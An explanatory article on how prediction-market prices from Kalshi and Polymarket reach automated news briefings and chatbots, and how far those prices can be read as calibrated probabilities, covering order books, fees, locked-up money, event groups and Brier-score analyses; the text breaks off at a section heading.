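# Prediction-market prices in automated news briefings: how reliable they are as forecasts

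## How a prediction-market price reaches an automated briefing

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade claims about future events, such as who will win an election or what next month's inflation figure will be. A claim pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price rises and falls with how likely traders think the event is. The two main exchanges that take real money from the public are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi, which dates from 2018, is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives. Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. In January 2026, its American arm, which is under the same regulator, offered only sports contracts. According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Deal With Dow Jones Brings Data to WSJ, MarketWatch, Barron's*, the kind of data Polymarket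 supplies to news companies comes from its older global platform, which the commission does not oversee.

Roughly 70% of Kalshi's visitors come to check the odds and 30% come to trade, by the company's own count, which appears in Fox Corporation's *FOX to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across FOX News Media and FOX One* (2026). Many more people see prediction-market prices on television tickers, on finance pages and in chatbot answers. Some see them in an automated briefing, a news summary that software compiles from data feeds without a person checking each item. The software is usually a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. Market prices suit such a program because each one is a single number that updates by the minute and seems to need no interpretation. How far a reader can trust that number as a forecast depends on what happens between the trade and the briefing.

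### A trade at 62 cents

People trade contracts, which are yes/no claims that each pay $1 if a stated condition comes true and nothing otherwise. On 17 October 2024, the latest trade in "yes" shares of Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning that year's presidential election was at 62 cents, according to the trading records that Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*.

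Leaving fees aside, a buyer would have paid $62 for 100 of those shares. They would pay out $100 if Trump won, for a profit of $38, and nothing if he lost, for a loss of $62. Trump won, and the contract settled at $1. The buyer could also have sold early. If the price had risen to 70 cents the following week, selling all 100 shares would have brought in $70, for a profit of $8 regardless of the election result.

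The same arithmetic explains why people read 62 cents as 62%. If the true chance of a Trump win is *p*, the buyer of 100 shares gains on average 100*p* − 62 dollars, which is zero when *p* is 0.62. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to make $8 and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 55% expects to lose $7 on "yes" and would do better with "no" shares, which cost 38 cents and pay $1 if Trump loses. Buying those pushes the "yes" price down. Polymarket tells programmers in its *Overview* that prices "represent implied probabilities", and the worked example there labels a "yes" price of 0.20 as a 20% probability. The law firm Katten and the consultancy NERA similarly describe the price in *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) as the market's collective assessment of the event's probability.

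Traders, not the exchange, set the 62-cent price. They post offers, each with a price and a number of shares, and the exchange keeps them in a list called the order book. If the highest offer to buy is 61 cents for 400 shares and the lowest offer to sell is 63 cents for 150, a trader can buy 100 shares at once for 63 cents each, but one who wants 1,000 has to pay more after the first 150. The two-cent gap and the size of the offers are signs of the contract's liquidity, which is how much a person can trade now without moving the price much.

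The "price" of this imaginary contract could therefore be 63 cents (what a buyer pays), 61 cents (what a seller gets), 62 cents (the midpoint) or the last trade price, which may have been 58 cents hours earlier. Polymarket provides the price, the midpoint, the gap and the whole order book through separate requests. Whoever writes the briefing software picks one of these numbers, and a reader who sees only "62%" cannot tell which one was used.

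### Event groups

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the platforms split them into several yes/no contracts on one page. One of Polymarket's own examples asks where Barron Trump will attend college, with a contract each for Georgetown, NYU, UPenn, Harvard and "Other". A set of related contracts like this is an event group. Both platforms call the single contract a "market" and the group an "event". Dune's *market details*, a guide to a database of Kalshi records, defines a Kalshi event as the group of markets that resolve based on the same underlying occurrence.

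The contracts on the 2024 election formed such a group. Jia and colleagues trace separate contracts for Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, Nikki Haley and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On 17 October, Trump was at 62.0 cents, Harris at 37.8 and the other three at about 0.1 each. The five prices add up to almost exactly $1 because only one of the contracts could pay. Prices need not add up to $1 in groups where more than one contract can pay. A ceasefire in May, for example, would pay out both a contract on a ceasefire by June and one on a ceasefire by December.

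A program that handles related contracts one at a time may include the Harris contract at 38% and omit the Trump contract, or fill half a briefing with contracts on the same event that differ only in their deadlines.

### What the data feed returns

Any program can get all of Polymarket's market data by sending a web request, with no account, password or payment. Polymarket returns a structured record for each contract, and Kalshi's equivalent has a similar structure. The table lists the main fields, from Polymarket's *List markets (keyset pagination)* and Kalshi's *Get Market*.

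| What the field holds | Polymarket's name | Kalshi's name |
|---|---|---|
| Title: the short question at the head of the contract | `question` | `title` |
| Label within an event group | `groupItemTitle` | `yes_sub_title` |
| Rules: the full text that states when the contract pays | `description` | `rules_primary`, `rules_secondary` |
| Resolution source: what decides the outcome | `resolutionSource` | no separate field in this record |
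| Deadline | `endDate` | `close_time`, `latest_expiration_time` |
| Price | `outcomePrices`, `bestBid`, `bestAsk`, `lastTradePrice` | `yes_bid_dollars`, `yes_ask_dollars`, `last_price_dollars` |
| Volume: the amount traded | `volume`, `volume24hr` | `volume_fp`, `volume_24h_fp` |
| Liquidity | `liquidity`, `spread` | `yes_bid_size_fp`, `yes_ask_size_fp` |
| Status: open, closed or settled | `active`, `closed` | `status`, `result` |

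Polymarket's full record has more than a hundred fields, so a briefing program has access to far more than a title and a price.

A program can misread some of the fields. Polymarket delivers outcomes and prices as two parallel lists, "Yes, No" and "0.20, 0.80", which the program has to match by position. If it mismatches them, it reports a 20% chance as 80%. Kalshi gives several end times for a contract, including when trading closes, when the exchange expects the contract to expire, and the latest it can expire. A separate field marks contracts that may close early. Kalshi also warns that the prices and status in this record can trail the exchange by a few seconds. That hardly matters for a morning summary, which people will probably read hours after the prices are fetched.

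### From the feed to a sentence

Jia and colleagues counted about 3.29 million contract records on Polymarket alone between October 2020 and September 2026, and found trades in about three quarters of them. No briefing can include that many, so any program that draws on the feed has to select contracts, and the easiest way is to sort them by trading volume.

The simplest pipeline starts with a request for open contracts. Polymarket returns 20 per request by default and at most 100, and it can sort them by fields such as volume and liquidity. The default order is ascending, so a program that sorts by volume without reversing the order gets the least-traded contracts first. The *Polymarket API Endpoints Reference*, an instruction sheet for an AI agent, includes a ready-made request for active contracts that have not closed, sorted by volume from highest to lowest.

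The program then keeps the top of the list, perhaps ten contracts, and copies two fields from each record into a prompt for a language model. For the contract above, the model would receive a title about Trump winning the 2024 election, the number 0.62, and an instruction to write a short news summary. The model then writes a sentence such as "Markets give Trump a 62% chance of winning." The program puts that sentence in an email or on a web page without anyone reading it first.

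The record at the first step included the rules, the deadline, the resolution source and the gap between buy and sell offers, but the prompt includes none of them. They are left out because rules can run to several paragraphs, and ten sets would swamp a short summary. The model has only a question and a decimal to work from, so it will write the same sentence even if the rules contain an exception or the last trade took place the night before.

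### Who uses the prices

News companies mostly keep a person somewhere in the process. CNN announced its deal with Kalshi on 2 December 2025. An automatic feed supplies prices to the network for an on-air ticker, and its journalists can use the same data for analysis and fact-checking, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi*. Two days later, Kalshi (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with CNBC, covering programmes such as *Squawk Box* and a ticker from 2026. On 7 January, Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) announced an exclusive arrangement that put Polymarket prices on the web pages of *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and other titles, in some print pages and in a calendar of company earnings. Yahoo Finance had already introduced Polymarket data in November 2025.

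TheWrap's *Inside Media's Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets* describes a CNN broadcast from January 2026 that showed both kinds of use at once. Harry Enten, the network's chief data analyst, had chosen a Kalshi contract on whether the United States would buy Greenland before the end of Trump's term. He said its price had risen from 12% before the American raid on Venezuela to 36% after it, and offered an explanation for why traders had moved. Meanwhile, a strip along the bottom of the screen showed other Kalshi prices, including a 28% chance that JD Vance would win the next presidential election. The strip gave viewers only a name and a number, much as an automated briefing does.

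Editors who use prediction-market data tend to describe it modestly. David Cho, CNBC's editor-in-chief, told TheWrap that it was "not the definitive word", and Dow Jones's Nolly Evans said that it did not replace polling or Wall Street estimates. Fox's agreement with Kalshi, dated 7 April 2026, leaves the use of the forecasts to editorial teams, according to DeFi Rate's *Fox to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across Platforms, Excluding Politics*. The joint announcement lists political storylines among the uses, but Fox News will not use Kalshi data in its election coverage, according to TheWrap's *Fox Corp, Kalshi Strike Deal to Bring Prediction Data to TV, Streaming*.

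Payments are part of the reason news outlets show these prices. Fox calls its deal a "sponsored integration", which TheWrap describes as paid product placement. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said CNN pays nothing to license the data, and a source told TheWrap that Kalshi pays both CNN and CNBC under their agreements. A price on the screen is therefore weak evidence that an editor compared its accuracy with that of other forecasts.

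AI products began using prediction-market data before most newsrooms did, and with fewer people involved. In August 2024 Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions in prose, began exchanging material with Polymarket. According to OODA Loop's *Prediction marketplace Polymarket partners with Perplexity to show news summaries*, visitors to a Polymarket event page saw a news summary drawn from Perplexity's search results, and Perplexity's answers could include charts that another AI service generated from Polymarket data. Traders could therefore read an AI summary of the news before trading, and the resulting price could appear in an AI answer about the same news. In March 2025 Perplexity added Kalshi's odds on college basketball, before and during games. Axios's *Perplexity, Kalshi prediction market partner on March Madness* (2025) cites a source who said neither company paid the other.

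Google added data from both exchanges to its AI-powered Google Finance in November 2025. A user can type "What will GDP growth be for 2025?" and see the current market probabilities and how they have changed (Dunnette, 2025, *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more*). The display is automated, though the user starts by asking a question.

ChatGPT is the largest newcomer of 2026. In July, OpenAI began to show Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches in some search answers, its first deal with a prediction market, according to *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate of Things* (Dellinger, 2026) pointed out that the companies had not announced the arrangement and that the answers did not indicate whether it involved payment. DeFi Rate tried a range of searches for *OpenAI Begins Showing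 Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results*. "France vs Spain World Cup" produced a card that gave France a 59% chance of advancing and Spain 41%, while "World Cup winner" produced no odds. The wording of the search, rather than a ranking by volume, therefore seems to have determined which prices appeared. The cards carried the label "Source: Kalshi" but no link to the contract, and in both semi-finals the figures differed by about one point from those on Kalshi at the same moment. That difference is trivial for a football match, but the missing link matters more because readers who wanted the contract's rules had to find them on their own.

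In October 2026, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok where to place a $100 bet on the Texas Senate race, ten times each. Their paper, *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, reports that several of the five chatbots' providers had built live market data into their systems. The chatbots sent the user to a prediction market in 48 of the 50 runs, although the question named none. Because the question was about betting, the result is weak evidence of how often the same chatbots would bring up market prices in answer to an ordinary question about the news.

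### Five assumptions

"Markets give X a 62% chance" is the sentence that comes out of the pipeline. A reader who relies on it assumes five things:

1. The price is a probability, so that 62 cents means a 62% chance.
2. Prices like this one are calibrated, meaning that contracts at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time.
3. Heavy trading marks out the contracts whose prices are reliable.
4. The contract pays on the event that its title describes.
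5. The software has reported the contract, its price and its date correctly.

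## When a price can be read as a probability

The usual argument for treating 62 cents as 62%, which Kalshi repeats in its guide to reading probabilities, is that buying and selling move the price to the point where traders' opinions balance. The argument needs four things to be true:

- People trade because they disagree with the price, and for no other reason.
- The price that balances buyers and sellers is the average of what they believe.
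- Trading is cheap enough that people correct a price they think is wrong.
- The number on a website or in a data feed is one at which people would trade now.

Even if all four hold, the price is only the traders' average opinion, which could be wrong.

### Whether the balancing price is the average belief

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, objected that nobody had shown why the balancing price should equal the average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), he built a simple model to find out what it does equal. In the model, many traders hold different beliefs about an event. Each has a fixed budget and is too small to move the price. Budgets can differ but are unrelated to beliefs. The traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average gain and not about the risk of losing everything.

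A risk-neutral trader who sees any advantage bets their whole budget. At a price of 70 cents, someone who puts the chance at 71% spends as much on "yes" as someone who puts it at 99%. The price therefore depends on how many traders' estimates are above it, not on how far above it they are.

Every "yes" share needs a matching "no" share. At 70 cents, 100 "yes" shares cost $70 and 100 "no" shares cost $30, so the numbers of shares match when 70% of the money is on "yes". Since budgets are unrelated to beliefs, 70% of traders must think the chance is higher than 70%. In general, at a price *p*, a fraction *p* of traders think the chance is above *p*.

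Many different sets of beliefs fit that condition. At one extreme, 70% of traders put the chance just above 70% and the other 30% think the event is impossible. The average belief across all traders is then about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0, or 49%. At the other extreme, 70% of traders are certain the event will happen and the rest put the chance just under 70%, for an average of about 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 91%. In general, for a price *p*, the average belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

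| Price of "yes" | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 20 cents | 4% | 36% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 70 cents | 49% | 91% |
| 95 cents | 90.25% | 99.75% |

These limits don't necessarily narrow when traders learn from the price. A trader who starts at 90% and drops to 80% after seeing a price of 70 cents still bets everything on "yes". Manski showed that the price stays the same as long as nobody's revised belief crosses it.

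Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied by changing the assumption about how much people bet. Their traders have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. Such traders never risk losing everything. They stake only part of their money, and they stake more the further their estimate is from the price. At price *p*, a trader with wealth *y* who puts the chance at *q* buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] shares, where a negative number means betting on "no". The amount is proportional to *q* − *p*, so buying and selling balance when *p* is the average of the *q*s, provided again that wealth and beliefs are unrelated.

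Suppose half the traders put the chance of an event at 40% and half at 90%, and each has $1,000. Their average belief is 65%. If the traders have logarithmic utility, the price settles at 65 cents, where each optimist wants about 1,099 "yes" shares and each pessimist wants the same number of "no" shares. If they are risk-neutral, they spend all their money, so at 65 cents each optimist would buy 1,538 "yes" shares and each pessimist would want 2,857 "no" shares. The price therefore falls to 50 cents, 15 points below the average belief.

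If wealth and beliefs are related, richer traders' beliefs have more influence on the price. If each optimist in this example had $3,000, the logarithmic price would rise from 65 cents to 77.5 cents without anyone changing their opinion. An article published by Santa Clara University criticizes news coverage on these grounds. CNN's Harry Enten had cited Kalshi for a 14% "chance" that Republicans would hold the House, and the article questions whether such a number is a chance or a wealth-weighted belief. In the logarithmic model, it is the latter. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this weighting could improve forecasts if people have become richer by forecasting well.

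Logarithmic utility is a convenient assumption, but real traders may be bolder or more cautious, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within about a point of the average belief, although the gap was larger with risk-neutral traders. Bolder traders moved prices towards 50 cents, and more cautious ones moved them towards 0 or 100. The gap between price and average belief grew when opinions were more spread out, and was generally very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents.

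The simulations differ from the table above, where the limits are tightest near 0 and 100, because the table describes the worst case and the simulations use more ordinary spreads of opinion. A small gap also matters more for unlikely events. In Manski's model, when a contract trades at 5 cents, traders' average belief could be almost 10%, nearly twice the price.

The field evidence mostly favours Wolfers and Zitzewitz, though it is indirect. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush winning cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz combined these numbers with various assumptions about risk and the spread of beliefs, and estimated that people on average gave Bush a 54% to 59% chance of winning. They also compared prices on a real-money exchange with 1.4 million probability estimates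 from a free American football forecasting contest, which had about 1,320 players per game. The prices were close to the players' average estimates.

However, the people in the contest may not have been the people who set the prices. The comparison also excludes the roughly 40% of players who often gave estimates of 0 or 100%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had reason to think these players were gambling on a prize, and report that excluding them made little difference. Still, in the model, extreme opinions make the price differ from the average belief. On another question, whether shares would rise by at least 10% in a year, survey answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With opinions that far apart, the simulated price depended heavily on attitudes to risk.

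By the final version of his paper, Manski had accepted the logarithmic result as one case among several. He concluded that price depends jointly on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call his model a worst case. That description seems fair for a contract priced at 40 or 60 cents when opinions are moderately spread, but it is less reassuring for a 3-cent contract or a question that splits traders into two opposing groups.

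*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats the dispute as beside the point, asking of the idea that price equals average belief, "But who said it was?" Supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict events well, which Manski did not deny. That is the claim a briefing's readers care about, since they want to know about the event, not the traders. Settling it requires comparing past prices with outcomes.

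### Other reasons to trade

Some traders buy contracts as insurance. A company that would lose $100,000 if a tariff took effect might pay 35 cents for a contract it thinks is worth 30, because the payout would arrive when it needed the money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume there is no hedging of this kind, and Kalshi lists it among the reasons that "yes" and "no" prices may not match up. Traders don't have to explain why they bought, so it is hard to tell how much of the trading in a given contract is hedging.

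Others trade for fun, or because they support one side. This doesn't distort the price if they all agree on each team's chance of winning and just want the cheapest way to have a stake. But if more of them want to back the Red Sox than the other team, the price of a Red Sox contract goes up unless enough profit-seekers take the opposite side. Whether they do depends on what it costs them.

### Fees and the gap between offers

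Soon after Kalshi opened, a company representative told the newsletter Astral Codex Ten that Kalshi charged a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars, and only to the person who accepts an existing offer. The fee on a 50-cent contract is 1.75 cents. Someone who thinks the true chance is 51% would expect to gain only 1 cent before the fee, so they have no reason to buy at 50 cents, and the price can stay there even if everyone agrees that it is slightly too low.

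Average fees are now fairly small. According to Sacra's *Polymarket's 0.3% Blended Take*, they are about 0.3% of volume on Polymarket, which began charging traders in January 2026, and 1.2% on Kalshi. But people who use Polymarket through the wallet app MetaMask pay a 4% transaction fee plus a variable fee of up to 7%.

The gap between buy and sell offers works like a second fee. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured it for 600 Polymarket contracts in early 2026. For contracts between 40 and 60 cents, the median gap was 4% of the midpoint, or 2 cents on a 50-cent contract. For contracts on unlikely events, priced below 10 cents, it was 18%, or about 0.9 cents on a 5-cent contract. Only 33 contracts were in that lowest band. More than four fifths of the sample concerned cryptocurrency or sport, so the figures for political news may differ.

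Fees and gaps also explain why the "yes" and "no" prices can add up to more than a dollar. On ForecastEx, another American exchange, a trade happens when the bids for "yes" and "no" total $1.01, and the exchange keeps the extra cent, according to Interactive Brokers. Astral Codex Ten reported that the two sides of an early Kalshi contract on New York closing indoor dining added up to 103%.

### Money locked up until the close

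Money in a contract can't earn interest in a savings account. Suppose that savings pay 4% a year and that "yes" costs 3 cents in a contract on an impossible event that closes in one year. A trader who bets against the event buys "no" at 97 cents and collects $1 a year later, a gain of 3 cents. The same 97 cents in savings would have earned 3.9 cents, so even someone who is certain that the event won't happen is better off keeping the money in savings.

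The break-even price is 0.04 / 1.04, or about 3.85 cents. Betting against the impossible event pays more than saving only above that price, so below it nobody has a financial reason to push the price towards zero. Locked-up money lets a price that is already too high stay there, but it doesn't raise the price by itself, because someone still has to be willing to buy "yes" at 3 cents.

People who buy "yes" give up interest too, but on a much smaller stake. If the true chance is *q*, neither side gains by trading a year-long contract at prices between *q* / 1.04 and 1 − (1 − *q*) / 1.04, a range that is 3.85 cents wide whatever the value of *q*. For an event with a 50% chance, the range runs from 48.1 to 51.9 cents, so the price could be off in either direction. For an event with a 1% chance, it runs from just under 1 cent to 4.8 cents, so almost all of the possible error is upwards. A price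 of 4 cents is therefore poor evidence that the chance is 4% rather than 1%. With a month left, the range is about a third of a cent wide.

Both exchanges try to reduce this problem by paying traders who hold positions. Polymarket has offered a 4% annual "Holding Reward" on thirteen long-running events, including Xi Jinping leaving power before 2027, "to keep long-term pricing accurate". If savings also pay 4%, the reward cancels the lost interest, and betting against an impossible event is profitable at any price above zero, before fees. Kalshi pays 3.5% on both cash and open positions to eligible US customers with an average balance of at least $250. That lowers the break-even price in the example from 3.85 cents to about half a cent, below Kalshi's 1-cent minimum price.

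The cost doesn't disappear entirely. Polymarket's reward covers only the events on its list, and both companies can change their rates. Some traders can also earn more elsewhere than they would in a savings account. Someone who expects to earn 10% a year from shares would still have no reason to bet against an impossible event priced at 5 cents in a one-year Kalshi contract, because the profit and interest together come to a little under 9%.

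### Which price appears on the screen

Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, or the price of the last trade if those offers are more than 10 cents apart. In Polymarket's example, the offers are 34 and 40 cents and the site shows 37%, though nobody may be able to trade at that price.

The switch to the last trade can produce odd results. Suppose a contract last traded at 55 cents yesterday, bad news came out overnight, and buyers now offer 20 cents while sellers ask for 45. Because the gap is 25 cents, the site shows the last trade, 55%, even though anyone could buy at 45 cents. A program that requests the midpoint from Polymarket's data feed at the same moment gets 32.5 cents, so two numbers that are both "the Polymarket price" differ by 22.5 points.

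Polymarket's documentation doesn't entirely clear this up for programmers. The sample responses in *Prices and Order Books* give one outcome a lowest selling offer of 8 cents, a midpoint of 8.5 cents and a last trade at 9 cents. A midpoint can't be higher than the lowest selling offer, so these figures either come from different moments or contain a mistake.

Kalshi is vaguer about its display. Its help page *How are prices determined?* ties the price directly to the market's perceived probability, while *Price Graph* warns that graphs "don't offer absolute probabilities". Neither page specifies which price Kalshi shows when the gap is wide.

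For briefing software, the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is usually better than the last trade price. Stokastic's *Kalshi Implied Probability*, a guide for sports bettors, recommends the midpoint because last-trade prices on thinly traded contracts can be days old. But the midpoint can mislead when the offers are far apart. If the only offers are to buy at 1 cent and to sell at 99, the midpoint is 50 cents, which doesn't indicate an even chance. The blogger whirligigbear, in *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, suggests reporting how much is on offer within 5 cents of the midpoint and treating a contract with nothing in that range as very thin. A briefing could also leave out contracts with wide gaps or print both offers, as in "between 20% and 45%".

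### Prices that add up to more than 100

The "yes" prices in an event group often add up to more than 100, even when exactly one of the contracts can pay. Suppose traders can sell "yes" shares in five candidates for 50, 30, 15, 8 and 5 cents, a total of 108. Buying "no" on all five would cost $3.92. Four of the five would pay out whoever won, so the trader would collect $4, a certain profit of 8 cents, or about 2%. If the election is a year away and savings pay 4%, the trader would earn more from savings, so the extra 8 cents can persist.

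Kalshi removes much of this obstacle by returning money that the trader can't lose. In its example, someone buys "no" on two rival candidates for a total of $1.30. At least one of those contracts must pay $1, so the trader has to put up only 30 cents. Under the same rule, the trader with five "no" contracts would have no money locked up and could take the 8 cents, minus fees, immediately. Kalshi argues that this encourages efficient pricing across related contracts.

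Arbitrage does not force the displayed prices to add up to 100, because the profit depends on what buyers are offering, not on midpoints. Stokastic gives the example of a Super Bowl market with 32 teams, in which the Rams had a 15-cent offer to buy and a 16-cent offer to sell. If every team had a one-cent gap, the offers to buy could add up to exactly 100 while the midpoints added up to 116, with no profit available. The total of last-trade prices can be even further from 100, since some may date from before the latest news.

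The simplest correction is to divide each price by the total. The five candidates at 50, 30, 15, 8 and 5 cents become 46.3%, 27.8%, 13.9%, 7.4% and 4.6%. This assumes that every price is too high by the same proportion. Gaps and locked-up money may instead add a similar number of cents to each contract. Subtracting 1.6 cents from each price gives the leader 48.4% and the last candidate 3.4%. Subtraction may be more accurate for outsiders, because *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found the prices of unlikely outcomes too high in many settings, particularly politics. But it can produce negative probabilities for contracts priced at 1 cent. The two-point difference for the leader will rarely matter in a news summary.

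Both corrections are wrong if the group leaves out a possible winner. When the listed candidates' prices add up to 85 cents and there is no contract for "Other", the missing 15 cents may reflect the chance that someone else wins. Rescaling is also wrong for a group of deadlines, because several contracts can pay out. If a contract for a ceasefire by June costs 30 cents and one for a ceasefire by December costs 55, the 25-cent difference is the market's estimate of the chance that the first ceasefire comes between the two dates.

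## What calibration is and how accuracy claims can mislead

In August 2026, a candidate named Hong lost an election in Wisconsin after Kalshi's price had put the chance of a win at 95%. Kalshi's founders answered critics that the price still gave the underdog one chance in 20. "5% is not 0%," Luana Lopes Lara wrote, according to Fortune (2026). She was right, but the company could give that answer after any upset. A single result can't show whether 95 cents was a good price. To find out, someone has to collect many contracts that traded at about 95 cents and count how many paid out.

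### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

Prices are calibrated if contracts at each price pay out as often as the price implies, or P(*Y* = 1 | *p*) = *p*, where *p* is the price and *Y* = 1 means the contract pays out. Of 200 unrelated contracts at 95 cents, about 10 should fail. Chance could easily produce 4 to 16 failures, but 30 would mean that 95 cents was too high.

Prices take many values, so analysts usually sort contracts into bins, such as 60 to 70 cents, and plot each bin's payout rate against its average price. Expected calibration error reduces that chart to one number, the average gap between price and payout rate, weighted by how many contracts each bin holds. The choice of bins can change the results a lot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got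 drastically different charts.

Polymarket uses "accuracy" to mean the share of contracts in which the favourite won. It counts only whether the price was on the right side of 50 cents, so a winning favourite at 51 cents counts as much as one at 99. High accuracy can even be a sign that prices are wrong. If every contract priced at 60 cents paid out, accuracy would be perfect but the prices would be far too low.

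Sharpness is how far forecasts lie from the base rate, which is the share of the events in question that happen. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of rain forecasts, describes the usual aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since anyone can say 1% or 99% at random.

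### The Brier score

The Brier score combines these qualities in one number. For *N* contracts with prices *p* and outcomes *y* (1 if the contract pays, 0 if not), it is the average of (*p* − *y*)². Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. A price of 95 cents on a losing candidate scores 0.9025. Forecasters worsen their expected score if they report anything other than their best estimate (Siegert 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*).

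The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between price and payout rate, so lower is better and zero means the prices are calibrated. Resolution is the average squared gap between each price group's payout rate and the base rate. It measures how well the prices separate contracts that pay from contracts that don't, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and it depends on the questions, not the forecaster.

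Take ten contracts, five at 20 cents and five at 70. One of the cheap ones pays and four of the expensive ones do.

- In the cheap group, one contract scores 0.8² = 0.64 and four score 0.2² = 0.04 each, for a total of 0.80.
- In the expensive group, four score 0.3² = 0.09 each and one scores 0.7² = 0.49, for a total of 0.85.
- The Brier score is 1.65 / 10 = 0.165.

Five of the ten contracts paid out, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The payout rates of 20% and 80% are each 30 points from the 50% base rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The lower-priced group is calibrated and the higher-priced group is 10 points off, so reliability is half of 0.1², or 0.005. The Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165.

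The table keeps the same ten outcomes and changes only the forecasts.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Favourite won | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.160 |
| 20% and 70% | 8 of 10 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.165 |
| 1% and 99% | 8 of 10 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 |
| 49% and 51% | 8 of 10 | 0.084 | 0.09 | 0.244 |
| 50% for all ten | no favourite | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

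Four of these forecasters have the same accuracy, although one makes very cautious forecasts and another is extremely overconfident. The last forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. Resolution is 0.09 for every forecaster that separates the same two groups, however extreme its probabilities are. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) uses "sharpness" for what Siegert calls resolution.

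### Correcting a price

If past prices were wrong in a consistent way, a formula can correct new ones:

logit(*P*) = *a* + *b* logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the price, *P* is the corrected probability, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). An analyst fits *a* and *b* to past prices and outcomes. If the prices were calibrated, *a* will be near 0 and *b* near 1. Medical researchers adjust risk scores in the same way, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces the method to Cox in 1958.

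The intercept, *a*, moves all the probabilities up or down. At 50 cents the logit is zero, so *P* depends on *a* alone. If *a* is −0.2, a 50-cent contract has a 45% chance of paying out.

The calibration slope, *b*, adjusts prices away from 50% or towards it. When *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so contracts on likely events are underpriced and contracts on unlikely events are overpriced. This is called the favourite-longshot bias. Le gives the example of a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before close, where a slope of 1.83 adjusts 70% to 83%. The same slope adjusts 30% to 17%. When *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme, and a slope of 0.7 adjusts 90% to 82%.

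Le's 83% figure leaves out *a*, which is reasonable only when *a* is close to zero. For example, if *a* is −0.6 and *b* is 1.2, a contract priced at 60 cents has a 47% chance of paying out, but using the slope *b* alone would give 62%. Briefing software would need both numbers to apply the correction. Le has published them for 216 combinations of subject, time left and trade size on Kalshi, though nobody knows yet how well they will hold for future contracts.

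### A Brier score of 0.025

*Are prediction markets accurate?*, an interactive analysis of 7,661 settled Polymarket contracts with data from April 2026, reports a Brier score of 0.025 a day before close and 0.042 thirty days before. Both look excellent compared with the 0.25 a forecaster would score by answering 50% every time.

Much of that low average error comes from contracts whose outcomes were hardly in doubt. Only the 2,000 or so most traded contracts had enough price history to score over time, and about 75% of those were priced below 5 cents. If those low-priced contracts added almost nothing to the total error, the remaining quarter averaged about 0.10, four times the headline figure. The author also gives conflicting accounts of what the sample contains. In one, questions with many candidates were left out, and in the other, each candidate was entered as a separate contract, which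 would explain why so many contracts were priced low and lost.

Readers most need help in the middle of the price range, where each bin had fewer than 35 contracts. Of 29 contracts priced around 70 cents, 96.5% paid out. The author thinks this could be noise. If the contracts were independent and each had a 70% chance, a payout rate this high would occur only about once in 2,300 tries. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation, though some of the contracts may have depended on the same events. A larger unsigned analysis, *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, found that 82.5% of 428 stand-alone yes/no contracts priced at 70 to 80 cents paid out, which is still above the price but by much less.

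Wide bins can also make calibrated prices look wrong for low-priced contracts. A reader of the 7,661-contract analysis objected that it compared payout rates with the middle of each bin. The middle of the 0-to-5-cent bin is 2.5 cents, but if most contracts in it trade at half a cent, calibrated prices would produce a payout rate near 0.5%, which the chart would wrongly show as an error.

### Easy questions

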